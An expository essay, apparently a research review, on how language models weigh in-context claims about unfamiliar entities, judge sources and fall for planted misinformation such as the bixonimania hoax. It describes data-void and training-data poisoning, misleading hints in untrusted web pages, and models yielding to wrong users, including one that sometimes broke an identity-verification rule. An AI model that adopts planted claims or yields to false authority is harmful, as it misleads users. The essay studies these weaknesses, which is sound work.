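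Familiarity seems to limit susceptibility without fully determining it. An entity's susceptibility correlated only weakly (−0.23) with how often the entity appeared near the correct answer in the training text. Entity-answer pairs that were common in that text seldom had high scores, while rare pairs had both high and low ones. So a model that has learned nothing about an entity can be very easy to sway with context, but isn't always.

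These scores are not acceptance rates. Du and colleagues found that contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher persuasion scores than other contexts for 59% of the open queries but only 34% of the closed ones. They also estimated each distribution from the next token alone, which adds noise when two answers begin with the same token.

### Conflicts with stored knowledge in current models

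Newer models very readily follow a false sentence in their context, even about things they know. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a certain film. The questions were divided into three groups by how many people read the subject's Wikipedia page. In one condition, the model saw a single sentence giving a false answer, followed by the question. In another, the model answered the question first, and a "new source" contradicted it in a later turn. Jeripity Venkata also ran a separate experiment with 100 questions, warning the model that the document might contain errors and telling it to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

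| Model | False sentence alone: obscure / famous subject | After the model had answered: obscure / famous subject | Told to use its own knowledge: all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% / 98.7% | 95.3% / 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% / 97.3% | 96.0% / 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% / 94.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% | 70.8% |
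| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% / 72.0% | 84.6% / 53.8% | 50.6% |

When the false sentence stood alone, fame made almost no difference in four of the five models. It mattered much more once the model had stated its own answer, except in Gemini. Telling GPT-5.5 its earlier answer in the same message as the false sentence had almost no effect. Stored knowledge apparently protects an answer mainly when something prompts the model to use it. A model has no stored knowledge about Ilse Varnholt, so I expect it to follow a single sentence about her almost every time, though this study included no invented entities.

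These rates don't show that the models were fooled, because a sentence followed by a question about it looks like a reading exercise, where the right answer is the one in the text. All five models gave the false answer every time when instructed to use only the document, but Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini mostly ignored the same sentence when instructed to use their own knowledge. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise finds that conflicts between context and memory do little harm on tasks that need little stored knowledge and a lot of harm on tasks that depend on it. It concludes that a model will go wrong if it always follows the context or always trusts its memory.

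The effect of familiarity also varies between models. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave 31 models false capital cities, 17 gave their memorised answers more often for frequently mentioned countries. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. These models may have been trained on so much text that they store even rarely mentioned countries well. Alternatively, the researchers' estimate of how often each country appears may not match Qwen's training data, which isn't public.

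Wording mattered more than familiarity in some cases. Rephrasing the question, for example by starting it with "Of course", changed how often a model gave its memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. All 31 models were more likely to follow a falsehood when it was presented in a fluent passage of about 120 tokens instead of one sentence. A model's susceptibility figure is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt used to measure it.

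Whether a fact changes over time may predict a model's resistance to context better than popularity does. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that it did, and that models were harder to persuade about changing facts than about fixed ones. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to an entity's Wikidata entry as the measure of change, but most of the facts in that study, such as a film's director, never change.

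Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, replaced the names, numbers and dates in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones, keeping the logic of each text intact. They then asked nine models the same kinds of question about both versions. All nine did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, but its accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

Replacing only some of the details made the task harder still. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the documents became wholly invented. Known names attached to altered facts are evidently harder for the models than names they have never seen. Only 1.0–3.2% of the models' errors on reasoning questions came from giving the real-world answer, so memory must interfere less directly.

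### How unfamiliar claims affect other answers

Claims about unfamiliar things can also change what a model says about familiar ones. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* tests this in 21 open models. The researchers put 100 statements about invented or fictional things into the prompt, then asked whether some other, true statement was true, false or neither. They measured

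retraction rate = true statements accepted before but not after / true statements accepted before

After reading about invented cities, the median model stopped accepting 51–53% of the true statements about real cities that it had accepted before. After reading about fictional cities, which the models had probably seen in training, it stopped accepting 17–27%. For word definitions, the corresponding rates were 49–67% and 29–34%. The difference was less clear for medicines. Many of the statements that models stopped accepting were obscure or ambiguous, such as the claim that Lima is in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio.

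These results don't show that the models believed the claims about invented cities. The models had to choose one of three letters, and choosing "neither" counted as a withdrawal. After a hundred sentences about places that don't exist, a model might take "neither" to be the expected answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fictional cities don't exist either, but it makes the withdrawal rates a poor guide to how models would behave in ordinary conversation.

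The researchers also trained classifiers on the models' activations and relabelled the invented statements as true. Fewer than 8% of the true statements changed category. But relabelling changes the classifier, not the models' input, so the small effect doesn't show that the models' own assessment of the statements stayed the same.

### The argument for deferring

There is a good argument that a model is rational to accept whatever a text says about a new name, even though this looks gullible. The model has no evidence against the text, and most people who introduce a name in writing are sincere. A model that did not update on such text would also be useless for reading documents about new products, patients or private individuals.

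Probability theory supports this argument more strongly than one might expect. Suppose Ilse could work in any of n towns, all equally likely. A writer names the right town with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other towns at random. If the writer names Tromsø, the probability that she works there is

(1/n) · r / [ (1/n) · r + ((n − 1)/n) · (1 − r)/(n − 1) ] = r

If the writer is right 95% of the time, the model should be 95% confident in Tromsø, even if there are 10,000 towns and Tromsø had a prior probability of 0.01%. Any particular town is improbable beforehand, but a mistaken writer is just as unlikely to have named that town, so the number of towns cancels out.

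The calculation depends on the towns being equally likely and the mistakes being random, and neither holds for every claim. A model with no facts about a name still has expectations about what is plausible. Suppose a leaflet advertises that Varnholt organs never need tuning. Say that one make of organ in 1,000 really is like that and its maker always advertises the fact, but 5% of other makers advertise it too. The probability that the claim is true is then

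0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 · 0.05) ≈ 2%

The model learned nothing about Varnholt organs in training, but it learned enough about organs and advertising to give the leaflet's claims less weight. An unfamiliar name can also be evidence. If a web page says Ilse has been a household name for the past thirty years, the model's failure to recognise her should make it less confident in that claim.

Plausibility can mislead in the other direction, since a model that rejected every implausible claim about recent events would reject a lot of real news. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested Llama 3.3 70B on false versions of events that happened after its knowledge cutoff. Even with no false information in the prompt, the model's answers often matched the false version. The researchers had chosen newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and these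 had seemed unlikely beforehand.

The premise about sincerity may hold for text in general, but it is weaker for prompts because someone chose the text in them. A person who wants to mislead a model has good reason to pick a name the model can't check. Fiction also introduces many names without any claim to truth, and sincere writers make mistakes. Sincerity is therefore a reasonable starting assumption, but a model should adjust it according to who is making the claim.

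A model can still answer from the leaflet if it attributes the claim to the maker, so documents don't become useless. But attribution is unhelpful when a user pastes in their own notes about Ilse and asks where she works, because they don't need a reminder that the notes are the only source. The argument for deferring is good for ordinary details such as a town or a job. It is much weaker when a claim is improbable, when its author profits from it, or when someone will act on it.

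### Using a claim without believing it

A high susceptibility score shows that a model uses the context, but a model can use a claim without believing it, as a student does when a maths problem begins "Suppose a train travels at 900 km/h". Slocum and colleagues propose three signs that a model believes a claim: it applies the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents facts it learned in training.

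They wrote 20 prompts for each false claim and kept the most convincing one. One claim was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The prompted models generally passed the first test, using such claims when writing software or working out consequences. But they often dropped the claims when another model argued against them or when told to reason from first principles. The models' activations for these claims also differed from those for genuine knowledge.

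*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* reports something similar for Qwen3-8B. When the unmodified model went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as the source. The researchers also translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong", which were much more prominent when the prompt contained a false claim than when it did not. The model was processing answers written by a specially trained version, so this shows how it registered the claim, but not what happened in its activations while it wrote its own answers.

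Most of those claims contradicted something the model already knew. A sentence about Ilse contradicts nothing, so the model may have no internal sign of doubt even if it is only going along with the text. Dropping the claim when challenged is also weaker evidence that the model was only going along with it. If a single sentence said that she works in Tromsø and the user then said it was wrong, a sensible reader would drop the claim too. A better test might be whether a model helping someone visit her would book a flight to Tromsø or suggest phoning her first.

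Activations alone can't settle the matter, because their meaning can change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to separate true answers from false ones using the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed a conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. For questions on that subject, the classifier's results reversed, and it classified false answers as true. Results for general science questions hardly changed.

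Science fiction stories had a much weaker effect than conversations in which the model appeared to have taken part, so the researchers think the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs. The same could happen with an invented person. If a probe marked "Ilse works in Tromsø" as true halfway through a conversation about her, the model might believe the claim, or it might only be playing a role.

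## Weighing the source

A model that accepts every sentence about Ilse Varnholt will be right only when the writer is well informed. Susceptibility scores don't account for whether the source deserved to be trusted. A careful reader practices source vigilance, adjusting belief in a claim to the reliability of whoever makes it and to the evidence offered.

The idea of weighing a source comes from research on people. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people could not rely on one another's word as much as they do without some protection against error and deceit. Part of that protection is paying attention to who is speaking. A reliable speaker must be competent (have genuine information) and benevolent (intend to share it). Both depend on the topic and the occasion. For example, you might trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less when she is selling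 one.

The other part is checking whether the claim is consistent with what you already believe. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Medical training takes too long for both to be true, so you must doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil's job. This check works only because you already know something about Gil. A model has no prior information about Ilse, so it can't detect a false claim about her town this way.

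People also have trouble with claims that connect to nothing they know. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had participants read statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept what they read automatically and reject it only afterwards. Sperber and colleagues disagree, because later experiments found no automatic acceptance for statements whose falsity would matter to the reader, such as "Patrick is a good father".

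A model can still check some claims about an unfamiliar name by their content, such as whether two figures in a leaflet can both be right. For an ordinary detail such as a town, though, it has little besides the source to judge. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) lists what a reader can consider about a human source, including who they are, what they stand to gain, what reputation they have at stake and how often they have been right. A prompt about Tomas Beckrell's honey may include only who the source is.

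### What a source's word is worth

The earlier calculation about Ilse's town also gives a benchmark for how much a source should change a reader's mind. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and the source is again right with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. Its word should then multiply the odds of the answer it names against each alternative by

r / [(1 − r)/3] = 3r / (1 − r)

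A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so the formula gives 1 and the source's answer carries no information. A source that is right 70% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 2.1/0.3 = 7. One that is never right multiplies them by zero, which rules its answer out. A reliably wrong source can therefore be useful if the reader knows it is reliably wrong.

The same source should change a model's beliefs about a novel entity much more than its beliefs about a familiar one. If a model considers four towns equally likely for Ilse, a source that is right 70% of the time should raise the town it names from 25% to 70%. If the model is already 97% sure of one answer about a famous person and gives the other three 1% each, the same source should raise one of those three only to about 7%. Misjudging the source's reliability therefore causes a much larger error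 when the person is unknown.

Agreement between sources adds evidence only if they are independent. If a second source is also right 70% of the time and reaches the same answer separately, the factor rises to 49 and the probability of Ilse's town rises to 94%. If the second source copied the first, the probability should stay at 70%.

### Hints from a dog and from a bad predictor

Small models fall far short of this benchmark. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three models of 2 to 4 billion weights multiple-choice exam questions, with a sentence saying that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was a particular letter. The researchers chose the letter without regard to whether it was correct, and sampled hundreds of answers to each question with and without the hint. On average, the professor's hint multiplied the odds of the suggested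 answer by about 47 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 31 in Gemma 4 E2B, while the dog's hint multiplied them by 11 and 8. The models sensibly gave the professor more weight than the dog, but the dog's hint should not have changed the odds at all.

The researchers then replaced the dog with an "independent predictor" and stated in the prompt how often it was right. They also stated that the predictor's errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, so the formula applies exactly. The table compares the factor by which the odds should have changed with the average factor by which they did change, converted from the study's log-odds.

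| Stated accuracy of the predictor | Bayesian benchmark | Qwen 3.5 2B | Gemma 4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 14.8 | 4.9 |
| 75% | 9 | 27.1 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 57 | 54.0 | 6.8 |

When a predictor that was never right named an answer, the share of responses choosing that answer rose from 49% to 79% in Qwen and 73% in Gemma, though both models should have ruled it out. Gemma's answers barely changed with the stated accuracy, so it relied far too much on bad predictors and far too little on good ones. Qwen's answers changed more, and came close to the benchmark for the predictor that was right 95% of the time.

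Small models may miss the reasoning step needed to see that a predictor who is right only 5% of the time is evidence against its own answer. That can't explain the result at 25%, where the model only had to ignore the hint. Both models did lower the odds of a letter when told explicitly that a professor thought it was *not* the answer.

Warnings only partly reduced the effect of hints. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the odds of the suggested answer by a factor of about 1.6 in both models. The researchers also put hints inside a mock web page, preceded by a warning that the page was untrusted and that the model should not rely on the suggested answer. The warning weakened these hints, but they still raised the odds of the suggested answer by factors of about 3 to 8.

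A possible cause is training that rewards a model for agreeing with suggestions. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny network with equal rewards for following hints from a useful source and a useless one, and it learned to follow both. They can't tell whether Qwen or Gemma learned the same behavior this way.

The questions were about familiar academic subjects, and the researchers say much larger models may behave differently. The same habit would do more harm with invented people, if it also applied to them, because multiplying the odds by 5 raises the probability of an answer from 90% to 98%, but raises that of one of four equally likely towns from 25% to 62%.

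### Judging a source by its kind

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on 373 fictional people, products, buildings and other entities. For each entity, they gave the model two tables that disagreed about one attribute, such as a person's nationality. They attributed each table to an invented source, such as a local newspaper, a civil registry, a named individual or a social media user. To measure the effect of the sources, they compared the model's answer probabilities with and without the attributions.

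All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. They generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. This is reasonable as a first guess, because a civil registry is probably a better source for someone's date of birth than a stranger online. But these agencies existed only as names in the prompt, and anyone can make up an official-sounding name.

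When a less credible source's information appeared more than once, models could come to prefer it to the more credible source's version. This is a clear error, because repeated copies carry no weight in the benchmark. With further training, Schuster and colleagues reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources.

A model given two conflicting tables and no other evidence could also say that the question can't be answered. When the researchers offered this option, most models seldom chose it, and the OLMo 2 models almost never did. Qwen 2.5 32B was an exception, giving it an average probability of 59% without sources and 46% with them. These results apply directly to invented entities, but the models are older, and real documents contain more clues than two tables.

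### Knowing who is better and acting on it

A source's record is better evidence than its name. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, built 500 fictional scenarios in which sources disagree about something the model can't look up, such as who has custody of an object. In one test, trusted checks had confirmed 7 of one source's 8 earlier reports and 4 of the other's 8. The researchers then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. In a separate conversation, they also asked the model which source had the better record.

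The swap effect in the table is the percentage-point change in how often the model chose an answer when that answer's supporter had the better record rather than the worse one. A model that always followed the better record would score 100.

| Model | Identified the better record | Swap effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
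| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues don't treat either answer as correct, since even a good source can be wrong. But the two answers are otherwise equally likely, so the evidence in the benchmark clearly favours the source with seven correct reports. Qwen3.8-27B could identify that source but still ignored it.

Other features of the text had large effects on some models. GPT-5.4 gave little weight to records but a lot to whether two reports came from separate evidence or the same original record. Changing the order of the reports shifted Qwen3.5-27B's answers by 44 points, which is hard to justify. When a trusted record settled the matter, nearly all the models that reliably followed the format were right at least 96% of the time, so the models differed mainly when they had to weigh uncertain evidence.

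Changing the prompt can partly correct a model's neglect of records. Restating the relevant facts after the scenario raised Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Arranging the same facts in a ledger didn't raise it further, but a ledger with a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4. The same treatment didn't improve the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's use of records. A user asking about an invented product might therefore get a better answer by telling the model to weigh each reviewer's record, but the result depends on the model.

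Two other tests found the same gap between judging a source and using the judgement. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro called a Reuters article more trustworthy than one from an unknown source, but failed to use this when answering. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.089 between how far models moved towards a source's claim and outside ratings of the source's reliability. The correlation with the models' own ratings was 0.46, so part of the problem was that they misjudged the sources. Larger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at weighing sources. Models can't check claims about an invented entity against what they already know, so they have to rely on weighing sources.

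### Oren, Teo and the river

Models can learn whom to trust from a track record in the context. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) invented a river village called Harrow, where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast each week whether the water will be high or low. The prompt gave 20 weeks of forecasts and outcomes. One man was right 18 times and the other 10, and Guan varied which man was more accurate. Six models then rated how likely new claims were to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100.

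On new river forecasts, every model rated a claim more likely to be true when the better forecaster made it. The difference ranged from 15.5 points in Llama 3.3 70B to 41.1 in Qwen3.5-27B. If high and low water are equally likely and the records reflect each forecaster's true accuracy, the difference should be 90 − 50 = 40 points. Qwen3.5-27B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 37.8, were close to this, while GPT-5's difference was about half as large as it should have been, at 19.3.

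Guan mainly wanted to know how far the trust extends. The models also rated explanations of events in the village, such as a summer fever blamed on either goat pens or the spirits of a burial ground. Five of the six models trusted the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more about natural causes, but less than 6 points more about spirits. Llama confined its trust almost entirely to river forecasts. Llama wasn't obviously wrong, because being good at predicting water levels is little evidence of knowing about fevers.

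How a forecaster explained his forecasts could also weaken trust in them. In one version, the better forecaster read a marked post in the water, and in another, he received word from a river spirit. His record was the same in both, but all six models gave him less extra credence about natural causes in the second. In Sonnet, his advantage fell from 22.9 points to 7.9. The models evidently used his account of his method to judge what else he might know.

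Everyone in Harrow is invented, so the result applies directly to novel entities. But the prompt contained a complete log with every outcome, which few real documents do. The study also used only eight pairs of explanations. The models gave numerical ratings, so the study doesn't show whether they would use the records equally well when giving advice.

### A reporter with no record

More often, a model has to rely on someone whose record it has never seen. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues studied this in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), using a game whose correct answer they could calculate. One urn contains mostly red chips and another mostly blue, and the model has to judge which urn is in use. It sees one chip, and another participant reports the colour of a second. The report is true 80% of the time, but the model doesn't know this and has to estimate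 it.

If a share p of the chips in the red urn are red (and the same share of those in the blue urn are blue), and the reporter is truthful with probability q, a report of red should multiply the odds of the red urn by

[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

With p = 0.7, a red chip that the model sees directly multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. A report of red from someone who is truthful 80% of the time multiplies them by 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6. If the person is truthful only half the time (q = 0.5), the factor is 1 and the report leaves the odds unchanged.

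Many models set q at exactly 0.5, often explaining that they had no record for the reporter. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose this value in 73% of games, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Models that choose 0.5 for this reason are treating a reporter of unknown reliability as someone known to be guessing. People who report the colour of a chip mostly get it right, so a model should start well above 0.5, even for a stranger.

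How the reporter was described affected this choice. Across one set of descriptions, GPT-5.6 Luna at high reasoning effort set q at 0.5 for 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white, given identical evidence. When it gave another estimate, it trusted the Black reporters slightly more. Some other models showed no such gap. A model that considers who is speaking can therefore discard what someone says for a reason unrelated to their reliability.

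After a mild warning that the reports were "not always accurate", Luna at low effort set q at 0.5 more often, and the racial gap widened. It did so for 72% of Black reporters, up from 34%, and for 37% of white reporters, up from 13%. Feedback, by contrast, improved the estimates. In a version with 12 rounds, the researchers scored the model's estimates and revealed the true chip after each round. Luna's average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76, close to the true 0.8, and the difference between Black and white reporters with identical records nearly disappeared.

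This is good evidence that models can learn from experience within a prompt, but it doesn't show that the learning helps them, because the same model assumed a reliability of about 0.81 without any scoring. A reporter who was usually wrong would be a harder test. The chips and participants were invented, so stored knowledge didn't affect the results, but a document about Ilse rarely comes with a series of past claims and a way to check them.

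### Statistics that cannot be right

A model can also check some of a source's evidence without knowing anything about the entity. Suppose a survey of 2,400 customers finds that 49% stayed with a product. Chance alone makes that estimate uncertain by about 2 percentage points either way, so a reported 95% confidence interval of 48.97–49.03% must be wrong, whatever the product is.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether six models apply such checks. They wrote workplace message threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of customer retention, the return on advertising or the prevalence of a disease. One source gave a bare number, described a plausible method, or added valid or impossible statistics to the method. The model then had to produce a single estimate. The researchers measured the source's influence as

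(model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (source's estimate − average of the other sources)

so 0 means that the model ignored the source and 1 means that it adopted the source's number.

When the models reviewed the retention claim by itself, they identified the impossible interval 95–100% of the time. They spotted the impossible figure in the advertising claim, which requires specialist knowledge, only 0–23% of the time. In the threads, impossible statistics were nearly as persuasive as valid ones. With no other source agreeing, Claude Opus 4.5's average score over the three subjects was 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. Across the models, adding impossible statistics to a description of the method increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

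Sometimes a model noticed the problem but still relied on the source. In one thread, the other sources put retention at around 82%, while an analyst reported 49% with an interval of 48.97–49.03%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the interval was suspicious, then estimated 52–55%, giving the analyst an influence of about 0.86. Opus questioned the interval in 15% of its written reasoning on the retention threads, but still endorsed the source in 65% of those cases.

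Part of this influence is legitimate, because a source that describes a sensible method deserves more weight than one that gives only a number. A reader might also take an impossible interval for a typo. But such an interval should at least lower trust in the source, yet on average the source gained influence.

Pradhan and Goley also tried instructions. A general request to evaluate the sources critically did not help. A checklist naming the exact statistical checks lowered Opus's score for impossible statistics from 0.67 to 0.28, but it also lowered the score for valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. They conclude that instructions produce blanket scepticism and that no model becomes selective. That conclusion seems too harsh on Opus, whose scores for valid and impossible statistics were almost equal before the checklist and 0.22 apart after it. GPT-5.4's gap also widened, from 0.10 to 0.28. The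 conclusion is mostly fair for the other models. A real user also would not know which checks to list.

The researchers found a matching pattern inside two open models. When a claim appeared alone, a probe could distinguish valid numbers from impossible ones, even on a subject it hadn't been trained on. In the threads, the same kind of probe did little better than chance, but a probe for whether the method sounded appropriate still worked.

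The disputed figures existed only in the threads, so models had little stored knowledge to check them against. The results should therefore transfer well to a new product whose maker cites a study. They suggest asking a model to examine the study separately before asking it to compare the product with others.

### When the user insists

The source is often the user, who may be correcting a mistake or trying to introduce one. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correction or Manipulation?* that a test has to include both cases. If the user is wrong in every test case, a model that never gives in looks vigilant, even though it would also reject valid corrections.

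They chose exam and mathematics questions that each of seven models answered consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer in the first group and the right answer in the second, using the same kinds of pressure. To separate discrimination from general willingness to give in, they calculated

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of cases in which the model gave in to a user who was right, F is the share in which it gave in to one who was wrong, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A model with H = 80% and F = 20% scores about 1.7. One with H = 95% and F = 80% accepts more corrections but scores only 0.8.

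Two versions of GPT-6 Luna did best, with scores of 1.5 to 1.8, and gave in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B gave in 96–100% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. Stronger wording made little difference, but naming a textbook had more effect, even though the models couldn't consult it. Compared with plain disagreement, a citation made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Wrong users cited invented textbooks and right users cited real ones, so a model that knew the real ones should have found the cases easier to distinguish.

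The researchers also instructed three models to change an answer only if a fresh check or checkable evidence supported the change. When the user claimed authority, the instruction reduced how often Llama gave in to wrong challenges from 97% to 11%, but also reduced how often it accepted correct ones from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna gave in less often but got no better at telling correct challenges from wrong ones.

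These were familiar questions, which a model can work through again when challenged. It can't work out Ilse's birthplace that way, so if the document says Oslo and a user insists she was born in Bergen, the model has to weigh the user against the document. It would probably be worse at telling correction from manipulation than these scores suggest.

A second experiment involved fictional customers who wanted to change the email address on an account. The rules allowed this only if a system message confirmed the customer's identity. Five of the seven models never broke the rule, including Llama, which had given in to almost everyone on the exam questions. Ministral 3B broke it in 36% of the unverified conversations in which the customer claimed authority. The customers were as new to the models as Ilse Varnholt is. But the system message settled who was verified, so the models didn't have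 to judge the customers' honesty, whereas a model has no such message when a user describes Ilse.

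## Planting false facts about unfamiliar names

A model has no stored facts that contradict a false claim about a name missing from its training data, and searching the web may not help either. If someone publishes a page falsely claiming that Tomas Beckrell won a national honey prize in 2025, a search for him may return only that page, whereas many pages would contradict a false claim about the capital of Poland.

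A data void is a topic or search term with little or no reliable content online. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2019 report by Golebiewski and boyd about ordinary search engines. After the mass shooting at Sutherland Springs in November 2017, for example, people published false claims blaming left-wing groups before officials had released any information, and searches for the town's name returned those claims. Readers of a search results page can at least see that the sources are blogs and forums, but a chatbot merges the same pages into one fluent answer, which hides how few there were.

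A data void differs from a novel entity. A phone released last week is novel to a model but may already have hundreds of reviews online, so a search will help. A data void can also exist for a familiar subject, such as a rumour about a well-known air show that nobody has denied. Tomas's prize is both novel to the model and in a data void.

### Two routes into an answer

A planted claim can reach a model through retrieval or training. In retrieval, the system searches the web when someone asks a question and puts the text it finds in the model's context. In training, the model absorbs the claim into its weights from the text a developer trains it on.

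A false claim can reach answers quickly through retrieval, because the system only has to find the page. The system can show readers the source by linking to it. The claim should drop out of new answers once the page disappears or better pages outrank it. A claim learned in training appears only in models trained after it was published, usually months later. Those models can repeat it without a search, but they have no link to show for it, and deleting the page doesn't remove the claim from their weights.

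A single web page is probably too little to plant a false fact through training data. Nutter and colleagues got a model to rate invented entities as almost certainly real, but they trained it on documents written for that purpose, whereas a stray web page is one among billions. Manipulating training data can work, however. *Generative AI and health misinformation* cites experiments by Alber and colleagues in which it corrupted medical models.

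The two routes can also reinforce each other. If a model learned an invented name in training, the name is familiar, so the internal signals that lead some models to decline to answer may not activate. A planted page that the system retrieves later would also agree with what the model recalls.

### Bixonimania

In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania. Its symptoms were sore, itchy eyes and discoloured eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how information travels from the web into language models. The name first appeared in a blog post on 16 March. Two preprints (studies posted without peer review) followed on 26 April and 6 May.

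She filled the preprints with clues that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser", and his university and its city don't exist. The ending "-mania" is used in psychiatry, not for eye or skin diseases. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), is credited to Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, and its title describes a trial with "an r-BS design". The acknowledgements thank colleagues aboard the Starship Enterprise, and the funders include a foundation named after Sideshow Bob from *The Simpsons*. One paper also contains the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

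Chatbots described the condition as real anyway. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted. Some of the questions named bixonimania, and others were about eyelid discolouration from blue light.

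When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested common explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. It is reassuring that the common explanations came first, but somebody who had never heard of bixonimania could still learn the name from a chatbot.

It is unclear why the clues made so little difference. Clinical wording may have made the false claims more convincing. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* describes a 2026 study of 20 models by Omar and colleagues, in which safety filters couldn't reliably distinguish true medical claims from fabricated ones phrased in familiar clinical language. The models may also have received only part of each paper. Guerra and colleagues speculate that search-equipped systems read only a short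 passage from the start of a page, in which case the model's context would not include a joke in the acknowledgements.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted her posts to enter models' training data. She expected them to end up in Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of the web that developers draw on heavily. But the earliest answers probably came from retrieval. In April 2024 the first blog post was at most a few weeks old, almost certainly too recent for a model already in use to have trained on it, and Copilot was connected to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Pure confabulation is less likely. Models often explain terms that don't exist, but nothing in the word "bixonimania" suggests blue light, so Gemini must have taken that detail from the planted posts or from the user's question.

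Chatbots were still suggesting the condition in 2025, and by then newer models could have been trained on the posts. Asking the same questions with search switched off would have shown whether the chatbots were relying on training or search, but neither the interview nor Smithsonian magazine's account describes such a test.

People also repeated the claim. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. Their paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* on 27 November 2024. In a paragraph about screen time, it describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the patients' condition and cites one of the preprints, which the researchers had evidently not read closely.

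Osmanovic Thunström thinks this citation made chatbots more confident that the disease was real, because the name now appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. That is plausible but hard to verify, because developers were replacing the models over the same period. The citation only repeated the preprint, so it added no evidence, but a model that weights sources by type would still favor a journal over a blog.

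Correcting the hoax took much longer than planting it. *Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026. The notice, *Retraction* (2026), attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and records that the authors disagree. *Nature* reported the experiment on 7 April, and three days later the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, which had been online for 23 months. Several chatbots then began to describe the condition as invented. The name now has a Wikipedia article, so a search finds accounts of the hoax. A model trained on web text from before the correction and run without search would not have those accounts.

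### The hot-dog champion

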